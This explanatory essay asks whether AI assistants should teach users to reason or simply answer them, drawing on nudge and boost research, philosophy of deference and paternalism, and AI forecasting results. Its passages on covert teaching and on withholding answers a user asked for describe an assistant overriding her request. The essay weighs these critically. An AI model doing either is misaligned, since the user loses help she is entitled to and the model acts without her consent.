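# Should AI assistants try to make their users better reasoners?

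## What it means for an assistant to improve its user's reasoning

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks given to it in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and its rivals include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask these assistants to explain a contract, draft a difficult email, solve a homework problem or make sense of a medical test, and they get a finished response within seconds.

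Very many people now use AI assistants. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In July, less than four years after ChatGPT launched, the company had announced its first billion active users across all its products, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Google's AI search summaries, which people see without opening an assistant, reach more than two billion people a month, according to Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues' *Positive Alignment* (2026). If tools this common make people even slightly better or worse at thinking for themselves, the total effect is large.

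For most of their history, AI assistants simply answered users' questions. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI introduced study mode and Google introduced Guided Learning, which respond to a student's problem with questions and hints so that the student does at least part of the work. Both companies still offer a general assistant that answers immediately.

An assistant can change three things about its user: the answer they leave with, the choice they make, and what they can do without help the next time something similar comes up. It can easily improve the first two without improving the third. Someone can leave with a correct answer and no idea why it is correct, or make a sensible choice only because the sensible option was at the top of the screen. The question of whether assistants should make their users better reasoners is about the third, so it can't be answered just by showing that users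 get good answers and make good choices.

Reasoning capacity is a person's ability to form and test judgements on their own. Researchers study it by comparing aided performance (results with the assistant available) with unaided performance (results after losing access to it). A good essay that a student writes with ChatGPT shows aided performance, so her teacher can't tell from the essay alone whether her capacity improved, declined or stayed the same.

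### The abilities in question

Reasoning includes at least five abilities that an assistant might try to build in its user. Weighing evidence is judging how strongly a piece of information counts for or against a claim, and changing one's mind by about that much. People have calibrated confidence when they are as sure as their record warrants, so that roughly 80% of the things they call 80% likely turn out true. Considering alternatives is looking for other explanations or options before settling on the first that comes to mind. Perspective-taking is working out how a situation looks to someone else, given what they know and want. Sustained attention is keeping one's mind on a task long enough to finish it.

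A person can be good at some reasoning abilities and poor at others. For example, many people who are good at sensing how others feel are bad with percentages. So the claim that an assistant "improves thinking" is close to meaningless until someone names the ability and describes what doing it well would look like. Together, the ability and this standard make up the developmental target, toward which the assistant tries to move its user. The standard is easy to define for calibration, since one can count how often predictions made with 80% confidence came true. It is much harder to define for perspective-taking, and people with different politics or religions may not agree on it.

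### Offloading, scaffolding, nudges and boosts

People have long let tools do some of their thinking, a habit psychologists call cognitive offloading. The review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines it as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less of the mind, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. In discussions of AI, the term has a wider sense, which is handing a mental task to a tool or another person instead of doing it oneself. The wider sense matters because an assistant can take over judgment as well as the remembering that a phone reminder handles.

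People offload mental work because it usually helps, but their performance can suffer when they lose the tool. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, a review, reports that in laboratory studies of memory, people did better when they could use notes, but those who unexpectedly lost their notes did worse than people who had relied on memory all along. These studies tested only memory, though, and the loss was a surprise. The gap between aided and unaided performance may matter little to someone who will always have their notes.

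Scaffolding is help that a teacher or tool withdraws as the learner becomes able to do the task alone. A parent holding the back of a child's bicycle is scaffolding if the parent eventually lets go. Companies use the word more loosely. In OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), "scaffolded responses" are divided into easy sections with the links between topics marked. This may well make a subject easier to follow, but it is only a clearer explanation unless the help is later withdrawn.

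The other pair of terms comes from research on public policy. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without removing any option or changing incentives much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous, and their standard example is placing fruit at eye level in a canteen. A boost is an intervention that builds a skill people can then use for their own ends. *Boosting*, a review of the field by Herzog and Hertwig (2025), compares the two. A nudge acts on behaviour, so once the canteen moves the fruit back, people return to their old eating habits. A boost acts on competence, and to count as one, an intervention must have an effect that outlasts the help. Whether a particular intervention does this has to be tested by experiment. A nudge can also work on people who never notice it, whereas a boost needs their attention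 and cooperation, which they can refuse.

Herzog and Hertwig also distinguish short-term from long-term boosts, which matters for assistants. A short-term boost helps a person understand one case, usually because somebody else has presented the information well, while a long-term boost enables them to present such information well for themselves.

### One question, four replies

A woman with no symptoms gets a positive result on a routine screening test and asks her assistant what it means. Of every 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and the test detects 8 of them. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 who are healthy, so only 8 of the 107 people who test positive are ill, or about 7%. Her leaflet gives the facts as percentages: 1% of people have the disease, the test catches 80% of cases, and it gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. From those percentages, she could easily conclude,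 wrongly, that she is 80% likely to be ill.

The assistant can simply tell her. Of 1,000 people, 107 test positive (8 who are ill and 99 who are not), so the chance that she is ill is 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. Written with the leaflet's percentages, the same calculation is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 ÷ 0.107 ≈ 0.075

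She now has the right number, and is probably a good deal calmer.

Or the assistant can nudge her by putting a large prompt to book a second test at the top of the screen, which she is free to ignore. The advice is sound. If the two tests' errors are independent, which is not always true of real tests, a second positive would raise the chance of illness to about 39%, and a negative would make it very small. But she can book the second test without understanding anything about the first result.

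A boost would teach her to turn percentages into counts of people. The assistant asks her to imagine 1,000 people, of whom 1%, or 10, are ill and 990 are healthy. The test catches 80% of the 10, which is 8 people, and wrongly flags 10% of the 990, which is 99 people. She then divides the 8 ill people who tested positive by everyone who tested positive, which is 8 plus 99.

The benefit to her shows only when she faces another problem. Herzog and Hertwig work through one from an outpatient clinic where 10% of walk-in patients have had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A certain set of symptoms appears in 80% of patients with sepsis and in 10% of those without, the same percentages as in the woman's test. Out of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of them show the symptoms, as do 9 of the other 90. The chance that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis is 8 in 17, or 47%. Someone who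 had learned to count people this way would get the right answer, but someone who remembered only that "a positive result means about 7.5%" would be badly wrong, because sepsis is ten times as common here as the condition in the woman's test.

Finally, the assistant could refuse to give the figure until she has tried to work it out. It might start by asking how many of 1,000 people she would expect to have the disease. She might learn a lot by doing the steps herself, or she might type any number to get past the question and learn nothing. Whether the refusal builds a skill depends on how the assistant responds to her attempt.

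The line between answering and teaching is less sharp than these four replies suggest. An assistant that explains its 7.5% by way of the 107 people has already given her a short-term boost, and an attentive reader might learn the method from the explanation. But the assistant would still have done the converting, and she might not be able to do it herself next month (retention) or on a problem that looks different (transfer). Herzog and Hertwig also warn that a boost is unlikely to work on people who lack either the ability or the motivation to develop the skill, and a frightened person reading a test result late at night may have very little motivation.

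### Five ways of offering the help

Suppose the assistant is going to teach her to count people. It could give her the same lesson in different ways, ranging from help she asked for to help she doesn't want.

Any general assistant will respond if a user asks it to show her how to work out a problem. Study products offer this as a mode she can select, and she can still get a plain answer to her next question when she wants one. A ChatGPT user picks "Study and learn" from a menu and can switch the mode on and off in the middle of a conversation. According to Google's *AI and learning*, Gemini users can choose a Guided Learning path that helps them find the answer instead of giving it to them.

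She can also choose a standing setting that has the assistant always make her attempt the numbers first. That way she decides when she is in a reflective mood what will happen when she is in a hurry. This resembles what Herzog and Hertwig call self-nudging, in which people arrange their own surroundings to suit their own goals. They describe a phone app called one sec, which interrupts users for a few seconds each time they try to open an app they have chosen to open less often. After six weeks, users were opening those apps 57% less. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a similar setting called Study Hours, which lets ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17 pick the times when study mode turns on automatically.

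A parent can also pick those times, and the teenager then has a default, a setting that somebody else chose. In the woman's case, the company would ship the assistant with teaching switched on, and she would have to switch it off to get plain answers. Defaults are among the most common nudges, so here a nudge delivers the boost. It steers her into the lesson, though it can't make her learn from it. Whether the default counts as a nudge depends partly on how easily she can find the switch, because Thaler and Sunstein count something as a nudge only if people can avoid it with little effort or expense.

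The assistant could instead teach her covertly, if its maker decided that users need practice and didn't tell them. It might leave the last division for her to do, or object to whatever she proposes, and she would think this was how it normally responds. Her skill might still grow, but the teaching would not be a boost by Herzog and Hertwig's definition, which requires that the person be able to see what the intervention is for.

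Finally, the assistant can withhold an answer the user wants now until she has made an attempt. Study mode also delays the solution, but the student chose to turn it on and can turn it off. ChatGPT for Teens goes partway towards withholding. When a teenager appears to be taking a shortcut through an assignment, a reminder can redirect them to study mode, though as OpenAI describes it, the reminder doesn't force them to switch.

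Laukkonen and colleagues use consent to distinguish guidance that users authorise because it serves their own longer-term goals from guidance where someone else sets those goals or enforces them on the users' behalf. They add that some people may want a system that just follows instructions, and that others should be able to choose one that fosters their long-term development. Under this distinction, users consent to help on request and standing settings, but not to covert teaching. Defaults and withholding are harder to classify, and the charge of paternalism, or interfering with people without their consent for their own good, rests mainly on these two.

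In schools, someone other than the user often gives consent. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced in November that Google was bringing Guided Learning to Search and to Google Classroom, its hub for schoolwork. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the Classroom version is going to schools that have already enabled Gemini. Google supports the move with its own trials. It also plans to keep its AI products off for school pupils until an administrator turns them on, and expects to make this change in early 2027. So the administrator decides whether a pupil's school account includes a tutor. But at home the same pupil can type the problem into a general assistant and copy down the answer.

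## Arguments for teaching the user and for simply answering

Philosophers argued about whether people should think for themselves or rely on those who know better long before computers existed, and most of what they said applies to AI assistants with little change. Even leaving aside whether the user has agreed to a lesson, there are serious reasons both to teach her and to just tell her the answer.

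### Reasons to teach

Immanuel Kant made the classic case for thinking for oneself in his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* He defined enlightenment as leaving behind a self-imposed immaturity, meaning the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. His examples were relying on a book in place of one's own understanding, on a pastor in place of one's conscience and on a doctor to choose one's diet. An AI assistant can now fill all three roles. But Kant blamed this immaturity on laziness and cowardice, not ignorance, so his complaint applies to someone who could work out what she thinks but can't be bothered, not to someone who asks for a fact she has no way of finding out.

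John Stuart Mill argued in chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859) that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and that people use them only when they make their own choices. Someone who does a thing merely because it is the custom makes no choice and gets no practice. Mill allowed that such a person might still end up on a good path and out of harm's way, but he asked what that person would be worth as a human being. He was predicting that unused faculties stay weak, and also judging that a life run on other people's judgement is poorer even if it goes well. The prediction doesn't settle which faculties need exercise, since a woman who has someone else do her tax return may still exercise her mind that evening by arguing about politics.

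A more practical reason is that assistants make mistakes, and someone who can't do a piece of reasoning will have trouble noticing when an assistant has done it wrong. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, mention people who had a language model write legal briefs and then filed them without checking. If the assistant had told the woman with the positive screening test that she was 80% likely to be ill, she would have needed to know how to count the 1,000 people to see the error. Still, checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and some ways of checking, such as asking a doctor, need no skill in the subject. The need to check is therefore a reason to teach people when to be suspicious and where to look, but only sometimes a reason to teach them the whole method.

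People also have to decide what they want. An assistant can plan a career for someone who wants to earn as much as possible or for someone who wants to be home by four, but the user has to know which she wants. If she is out of the habit of asking herself, she may accept whatever goal the assistant's suggestions are based on. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher discusses a similar warning from David Krakauer, who compares users of recommendation software to the sailors in the *Odyssey* who ate the lotus and stopped wanting to go home. Danaher replies that nobody's goals have ever been entirely of their own making, and that the Church severely restricted the choices of ordinary Europeans for centuries. He is more worried that most assistants come from companies whose interests may differ from their users'.

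### Reasons to answer

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each had good reason to believe the result because each had good reason to believe that the others had done their parts properly. A layperson who insisted on judging the result by her own grasp of particle physics would be less rational than one who took the physicists' word for it. This argument is harder to apply to assistants because scientists also check each other's work, while the user may be the only person who sees an assistant's answer.

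Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In her view, once someone recognises that an authority is more likely than she is to reach the truth in some area, she should let its judgement replace her own reasons instead of adding it to them. Lange considers what this would mean for AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), and explains that the case for such deference rests on track records. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, a user gets 70% right, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions they will disagree about 34, and the assistant will be right about 27 of those. If the user always defers, she gets 90 right. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets only 80.

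Lange thinks that full replacement is a mistake with AI. A system that is nearly always right can seem to have taken everything into account when it hasn't, and it doesn't hesitate or look doubtful as a human expert might. He would have people defer by default, except when the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably didn't consider. In the example, her own judgement is worth using if it helps her pick out the 7 disagreements in which she is right. That skill is probably easier to acquire than getting 90% of the answers right herself. Lange also expects experts who defer in this way to keep their expertise. This is less convincing, because a doctor who steps in only when something looks wrong may get very little practice at diagnosis.

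Another argument for answering is that people who rely on a tool can still be thinking for themselves. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address just as other people recall it, and Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of his mind. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, report three conditions that Clark set for counting a resource as part of someone's mind: it must be reliably available and regularly used, its user must endorse what it provides more or less automatically, and the information must be easy to get at when needed. If an assistant meets these conditions, testing a user without it is a bit like testing her with part of her brain switched off.

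As Erler and Müller point out, this reply depends on a controversial theory. It is also strange to want automatic endorsement here. Otto has some reason to trust his notebook because he wrote it himself. A user who automatically accepts what an assistant tells her has given up the checks that Lange wants her to keep, and the company that runs the assistant can change it overnight.

### When losing a skill matters

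In 1911, the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which an army has to save for decisive moments. Danaher uses this idea to argue for AI assistants, which could take over trivial mental work and leave people more time for important thoughts. The writer Nicholas Carr doubts that this would happen, because he thinks some experiments with puzzles suggest that relying on software weakens the mind. If it does, people who let software handle small matters may lose the ability to manage large ones.

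Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at the tasks they hand over, but he doesn't think this is enough to make handing them over a bad idea. He is bad at tracking his own spending and finds it very boring. His bank now sorts his purchases into categories and suggests a budget, and as a result he saves more each month, though he no longer tries to keep a running total in his head. To object to assistants in general, Carr would have to show that the damage spreads beyond the task handed over, or that it affects an ability so valuable in itself that life would be much worse without it.

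Danaher thinks that losing a skill that is only a means to an end matters if the person might lose access to the tool that replaces it. How much effort to put into staying self-reliant depends on how likely that is and how bad it would be. Since people today are rarely cut off completely, he suspects that much of this effort would be wasted. He also points out that assistants may help people think. Research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggests that people who are short of money or time become so preoccupied with the shortage that they have less attention for anything else. An assistant that takes on some of the mental work might leave them better able to deal with their problems.

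Danaher advises avoiding AI help if the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread and the practical benefits are slight. This is sensible, but it rules out very little, because the practical benefits of a good assistant are rarely slight. It doesn't cover the hard case, where the help is extremely useful and the task is worth doing oneself. Danaher was writing in 2018, when Siri and Google Assistant mostly searched, scheduled and sent messages. People can now consult an assistant about nearly every judgement they make, so it is much less safe to assume that any loss will stay within one task.

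### A rule of thumb

A simple rule captures the practical side of this. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are made up. An assistant should teach when

(future occasions) × (share faced without reliable help) × (benefit per occasion) > extra cost now

Suppose the woman with the screening result will come across 20 more risks stated as percentages, in leaflets, in the news and at the doctor's. Suppose also that she will face a quarter of them without reliable help, and that knowing how to count people will be worth 3 minutes to her each time she does. The benefit is 20 × 0.25 × 3 = 15 minutes, which justifies a 10-minute lesson. If she faces only 5% of them without reliable help, the benefit is 3 minutes, and the assistant should just tell her the answer. The lesson breaks even if she faces one in six of the risks without reliable help.

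That share includes times when her phone is dead, when she is talking to a consultant who wants a decision, and when she is sitting an exam. It also includes times when she can use the assistant but it gives her a wrong answer. As assistants become more accurate and easier to consult in the middle of a conversation, the share will fall, and under this rule the case for teaching will weaken.

The average benefit may be far more than 3 minutes if, on one of the 20 occasions, the lesson keeps her from agreeing to an operation she doesn't need. But the calculation assumes that the lesson works. If it has only an even chance of working, the expected benefit in the first case drops from 15 minutes to 7.5, which no longer justifies the 10 minutes. The burden of a lesson also varies, and may be much greater for a frightened person than it would be for her the following week.

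The rule also treats reasoning only as a means to good results. If Mill was right that it is valuable in itself, then the occasions when she has reliable help count too, because she gains something by working out the answer herself. One could add this gain to the left-hand side. At a 5% share, it would need to be worth more than 7 minutes in total to justify the lesson. But most people who value reasoning for its own sake don't think its value should be measured in minutes. They should also want more than a lesson, since on Mill's view the value lies in using a faculty, and she would have to keep doing the sums even when asking would be quicker.

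### Advisers on moral questions

Philosophers most often claim that reasoning is valuable in itself when they discuss moral decisions. Erler and Müller see nothing wrong with a man letting a financial adviser, human or artificial, manage his retirement savings because he would rather do something else with his time. But they think someone who always deferred to a machine on serious moral choices, and could only repeat its reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of himself.

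*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) is the best-known proposal for a machine that gives moral advice. It builds on the philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of an ideal observer, who knows all the relevant facts and judges them consistently and without passion or self-interest. The adviser would have some of these qualities but would work from the user's own principles. For example, a man deciding whether to move his mother, who has dementia, into a care home against her wishes might want to be a good Catholic but not know what that required of him. He could pick a version of the adviser designed by Catholic experts, and it would recommend what to do. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this would respect his autonomy and even enhance it, since the advice would follow from values he had chosen.

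Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that a user who picks his values and gets recommendations based on them would still be too passive. He only has to accept or reject each recommendation. He needn't understand how it follows from his values, so if the machine broke down, he might decide no better than before. The machine also wouldn't give him any reason to question the values he started with. One reply, which Erler and Müller make, is that he can read the machine's justification and overrule the machine if he disagrees, and that this could enrich his thinking. This reply has some force for present-day assistants, which will explain their answers in as much detail as the user wants. But he may not read the explanation, and following someone else's argument takes less skill than constructing one.

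Lara and Deckers would have the assistant question him instead, as Socrates questioned people. The man always speaks first and makes the final decision. If he proposes the care home because his mother would be safer there, the assistant asks what evidence he has. If he says that this would be abandoning her, it asks what he means by "abandoning". If he appeals to everyone's happiness at one point and to her right to choose at another, it asks which he would put first when they conflict. It might also warn him that he has slept badly and should perhaps wait. After he decides, it can advise him on how to carry out the decision.

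But many people won't put up with this. In a later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) concedes that the questions will confuse users and often be unpleasant, and that only those who already think an examined life worth living will take part. They may be the people who need it least. Lara expects that the others would learn to decide well on their own if they persisted, but the machine didn't exist when he made this prediction. The decision itself may also suffer. After a long series of questions, a man who reasons badly may make a decision that is worse for his mother than what a good adviser would have recommended in a sentence.

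Landes and colleagues defend the Socratic design by distinguishing deference from inspiration. Someone who takes a friend's word that it is raining has deferred to him. If he points at the window instead and she looks, he has inspired her to find out for herself. They agree that deference is often better, since nobody today can observe who the last Byzantine emperor was. But they think that in morality people need understanding as well as correct beliefs. Someone who knows only that it is wrong to steal from a friend has little to go on in a new kind of case, while someone who understands why can work it out. They conclude that moral advisers should be "inspiration and not authority machines".

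Whether an assistant prompts users to think or simply tells them what to do depends partly on their attitude to it. A diner may hear "Are you sure you want to order steak?" as an instruction. If the assistant tells her that steak is the right choice because it will give her the most pleasure, she might start to think about whether pleasure is what matters. So programming an assistant to ask questions isn't enough. Landes and colleagues want users to take it seriously enough to think about its output but not so seriously that they obey it, and they admit that this balance is hard to strike.

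Their argument has a gap. They define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, such as a greater willingness to give up something for others, but most of their case against deference is about understanding. People can understand why they should visit their mothers and still not go. The argument also gives little support to teaching outside ethics. They accept taking a physicist's word for why the sky is blue, and the same would seem to apply to taking a reliable assistant's word on a tax form.

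### When the assistant is the better forecaster

Forecasting is a good example of where AI may reason better than the user, because anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how deeply eminent cold war analysts disagreed, and wondered what it meant to call them experts. We can judge expertise by scoring forecasts, and AI systems now score very well. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, with a human second and AI systems in five of the top ten places.

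In other comparisons, the best systems forecast about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Most users are not professional forecasters, and soon they won't need a specialised system to get better forecasts than their own. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

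This removes much of the practical reason to teach people to forecast elections or oil prices. A user who overrules a better forecaster will usually end up with worse forecasts, for the same reason as the user who was right 70% of the time. The rule of thumb leads to the same conclusion, because becoming a good forecaster takes far longer than ten minutes and she will rarely need to forecast an oil price quickly without her phone.

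She still needs to know which forecaster to trust. In the results Wilson reports, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, so she can't rely on just any bot. She also has to know what a probability means. If the assistant gives a 20% chance of rain on her wedding day and it pours, that doesn't show the forecast was bad. Whether 20% is enough to justify hiring a tent depends on her budget and how much she minds getting wet. Sometimes she will also know something the assistant doesn't. If she asks when her kitchen will be finished, the assistant may not know that her builder has just fallen out with his business partner. She can tell it, but only if she realises this matters.

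If forecasting is worth doing for its own sake, being worse than a machine is no reason to stop. People still play chess decades after a computer beat the world champion. A machine that is better than its users may even be a better teacher. Landes and colleagues cite research finding that professional players of the board game Go improved after studying how AI systems play it.

The forecasts people most need for their own decisions are often conditional. Someone with a job offer in another city wants to know how happy she would be if she took it and how happy if she stayed. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the things researchers still have to test AI on, and gives the example of how an election result would change the chances of a stock market crash. Her question would be harder to score than the election example, because nobody will ever find out how the choice she turned down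 would have gone.

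## Paternalism and autonomy objections

Someone may not want a lesson even if it would do her good, and it may not be the assistant's place to give it. The woman with the screening result asked a question, and she might feel insulted if the assistant gave her an arithmetic exercise. Whether her complaint would be justified depends on how the assistant offers the lesson.

### What makes help paternalistic

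The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because it believes she will be better off. Someone who throws away his brother's cigarettes to protect his brother's lungs meets all three, unless his brother asked him to. Secret interference also meets the consent condition, because a person who doesn't know about it hasn't agreed to it, even though she hasn't objected.

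By Dworkin's definition, a company is paternalistic when it interferes with users only because it believes this will benefit them. If it makes its assistant ask more questions because this keeps people in the app longer, it isn't being paternalistic but is using them, which is worse.

Paternalism can be soft or hard. In an example that goes back to Mill, a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge speaks only Japanese, so nobody nearby can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knew about the damage, and would let him cross if he did. A hard paternalist might stop him even if he knew. Joel Feinberg defended the soft view, on which others may inform people who aren't acting fully voluntarily, or point out flaws in their reasoning, but must respect a voluntary choice that follows. An assistant built on Feinberg's principle could ask a student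 whether she wants to try the problem first, but would have to answer if she said no.

Teaching someone to reason usually aims to improve their beliefs, not directly their health or finances. In the 1990s, Alvin Goldman introduced the term epistemic paternalism for cases such as a judge keeping evidence from a jury that would probably misjudge its weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij later proposed a broader definition, which *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good* (Croce, 2020) sets out. Under this definition, epistemic paternalism means limiting someone's freedom to inquire as she sees fit, without consulting her, in order to make her epistemically better off. Being epistemically better off might mean having more true beliefs or, on some accounts, more understanding or better intellectual habits.

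Jackson points out in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* that one person could consult another, hear her say no and interfere anyway, which still looks like paternalism. Jackson would therefore require a lack of consent rather than a lack of consultation. The interference would also have to be intentional and significant, because otherwise ordinary conversation might count as paternalism.

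### The five ways of helping

If the woman asks the assistant to teach her to count people, she has consented and it isn't interfering with anything. A standing setting is slightly different, because on a busy evening she may want a plain figure and get a question instead. But she agreed to this beforehand, and if she can turn the setting off, she has little to complain about.

A company sets a default without asking the user, so whether the default is paternalistic depends on whether it interferes with her. If she can get the plain answer by clicking a clearly labelled button, she loses a few seconds, which is hardly significant in Jackson's sense. If the switch is four menus deep or resets with each new conversation, the default does interfere with her.

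Covert teaching meets every condition for paternalism. A user can't object to a lesson she doesn't know about, even one as seemingly harmless as being left one last division to do. Withholding the answer also interferes with her without her consent. But if the assistant asks whether she would like to try first, and refuses to answer even after she says no, it isn't being paternalistic by Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, because it has consulted her. That is a good reason to prefer Jackson's definition.

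The table assumes that the maker's only motive is to improve the user's reasoning, so all five meet the condition about her good.

| Way of offering help | Interferes with her choices or inquiry | No consent | No consultation | Aims at her good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help on request | No | No | No | Yes |
| Standing setting she chose | A little, when she later wants a plain answer | No | No | Yes |
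| Default with a switch | Hardly, if the switch is easy to find | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covert teaching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding the answer | Yes | Yes | Only if the assistant didn't ask her first | Yes |

### An adult who wants the answer

A company could deny that withholding an answer interferes with anyone. Dworkin counts withholding information as a clear interference when a person has a right to it, but users have no right to have a company's assistant do their arithmetic. He also describes a father who doubts that his daughter can handle money and leaves her share to a sibling to use in her interests. She had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that he interfered with her liberty. By the same reasoning, a company may sell a tutor that never gives answers, and people who dislike it needn't buy it.

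But the woman is using a general assistant, which she chose because it answers questions. Dworkin also counts imposing requirements or conditions as a clear case, and "try it yourself first" is a condition. How much it limits her depends on her alternatives. If she can switch to a rival assistant in ten seconds, the condition limits her very little, but it also teaches her very little, because she will switch. A refusal is likely to change her behaviour only when she has no alternative, which is when it is hardest to justify.

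The best defence of refusing is that it protects her autonomy in the long run. Mill thought that the law should not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Someone who hands over every judgement for ten years might also end up less free. But slavery is total and hard to leave, whereas she can start doing her own sums again whenever she likes. If the danger is the overall pattern, the assistant can describe it to her and let her decide, which is all that Feinberg's view allows.

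Ahlstrom-Vij's own test for when epistemic paternalism is justified also counts against refusing her. The test requires that the interferer's other reasons support the interference or at least not count against it. Here they count against it, because the woman is frightened and it is late at night. Croce reports that Emma Bullock thinks hardly any interference could pass this test, because overriding someone's control of her own inquiry always counts against interfering.

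Bullock also challenges two justifications for epistemic paternalism. If the aim is the person's wellbeing, that may sometimes favour leaving her with flattering false beliefs that protect her from depression. If better beliefs are instead valuable in themselves, it is unclear why that value should outweigh her right to run her own inquiry.

Croce replies with the case of a gifted mathematics student at MIT who meets a famous problem for the first time. His professor lets him struggle with it without telling him that mathematicians solved it long ago. He can't tell beforehand what he would learn from the struggle, so Croce doubts that he is competent to decide whether to have the answer. That doubt is plausible for someone who went to MIT to be trained by experts. But hardly anyone knows beforehand exactly what they will get out of a lesson. If that made people incompetent to refuse lessons,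 any expert could justify withholding answers from any adult.

### Choice engines, questions and boosts

In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) describes three camps in the wider dispute about what to do when people reason badly. Coercive paternalists favour mandates and bans, libertarian paternalists favour nudges, and antipaternalists would at most offer boosts. He thinks the right choice depends on the circumstances. Compulsion is easier to defend when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, and leaving people alone makes most sense when they want different things, are well informed and aren't biased. An assistant's users range from schoolchildren to surgeons, so by this reasoning it would make little sense to require all of them to do exercises.

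Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (February 2026) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that make up for people's missing information and biases while leaving them free to choose. He argues that because these systems can adapt to each person, they can respect differences in what people care about. He accepts that companies or governments could use choice engines to exploit people, and he wants legal safeguards. A good choice engine could improve many people's decisions without making anyone a better reasoner.

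The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* attacks the proposal for this reason. A woman who lets the engine choose her car may get a better car, but she hasn't weighed price against safety or asked herself what she wants from a car. Deferring once is trivial. If she does it for every important choice over a decade, the essay argues, she will still be free to overrule the engine but will no longer have the judgement to do so well. Deferring becomes more sensible as the engine improves, so she gets less practice.

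This resembles Carr's worry about software, and Danaher's reply applies here too. He argues that the critic has to show that the loss spreads beyond the choices people hand over.

*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025), which the Cosmos Institute helped to fund, argues that AI makes nudging more dangerous because nudges can be personal and constant. Everyone who buys a fizzy drink sees the same warning label, so people can argue about whether it should be there. If an assistant warns one person about sugar and says nothing to another, they have no common experience to argue about. Telling everyone that the assistant may contain nudges would help little, much like a cookie banner. Koralus also worries that if one system steers very many decisions, people will have fewer chances to discover that its model of the world is wrong.

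Like Lara and Deckers, Koralus wants assistants to ask questions, because when a question leads people to change their minds, the conclusion can still be their own. Suppose someone believes that knowledge is justified true belief. A philosopher asks her whether a man knows the time if he checks a broken watch at noon and it happens to show noon. Most people say no and start to doubt the definition, and they make that judgement themselves even though the philosopher prompted it. Koralus's model for an assistant is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions and doesn't mind if she reaches a different conclusion.

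Questions can steer people too, as Koralus admits. A food delivery app might ask a hurried customer whether he has seen what is most popular nearby, and he might order that instead of the fish he would have chosen after thinking about it. Koralus's test is whether the question helps someone reach a judgement that would survive other relevant questions. But somebody has to decide which questions are relevant, and the user may not notice the ones the assistant leaves out. His argument also doesn't justify questioning people who want an answer. He wants users to control their own assistants, so his proposal makes most sense as something they would choose.

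Herzog and Hertwig see people's ability to refuse to cooperate with a boost as a moral reason to prefer it to a nudge. *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) adds a practical reason. If people have no part in a change to their behaviour, the change may not last, and they may rebel against it or lose trust in whoever arranged it.

But people can cooperate under pressure. A user may type in her own attempt only because the assistant won't answer otherwise. A boost that needs her cooperation is hard to give secretly, but it can still be involuntary.

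### The argument over breast screening

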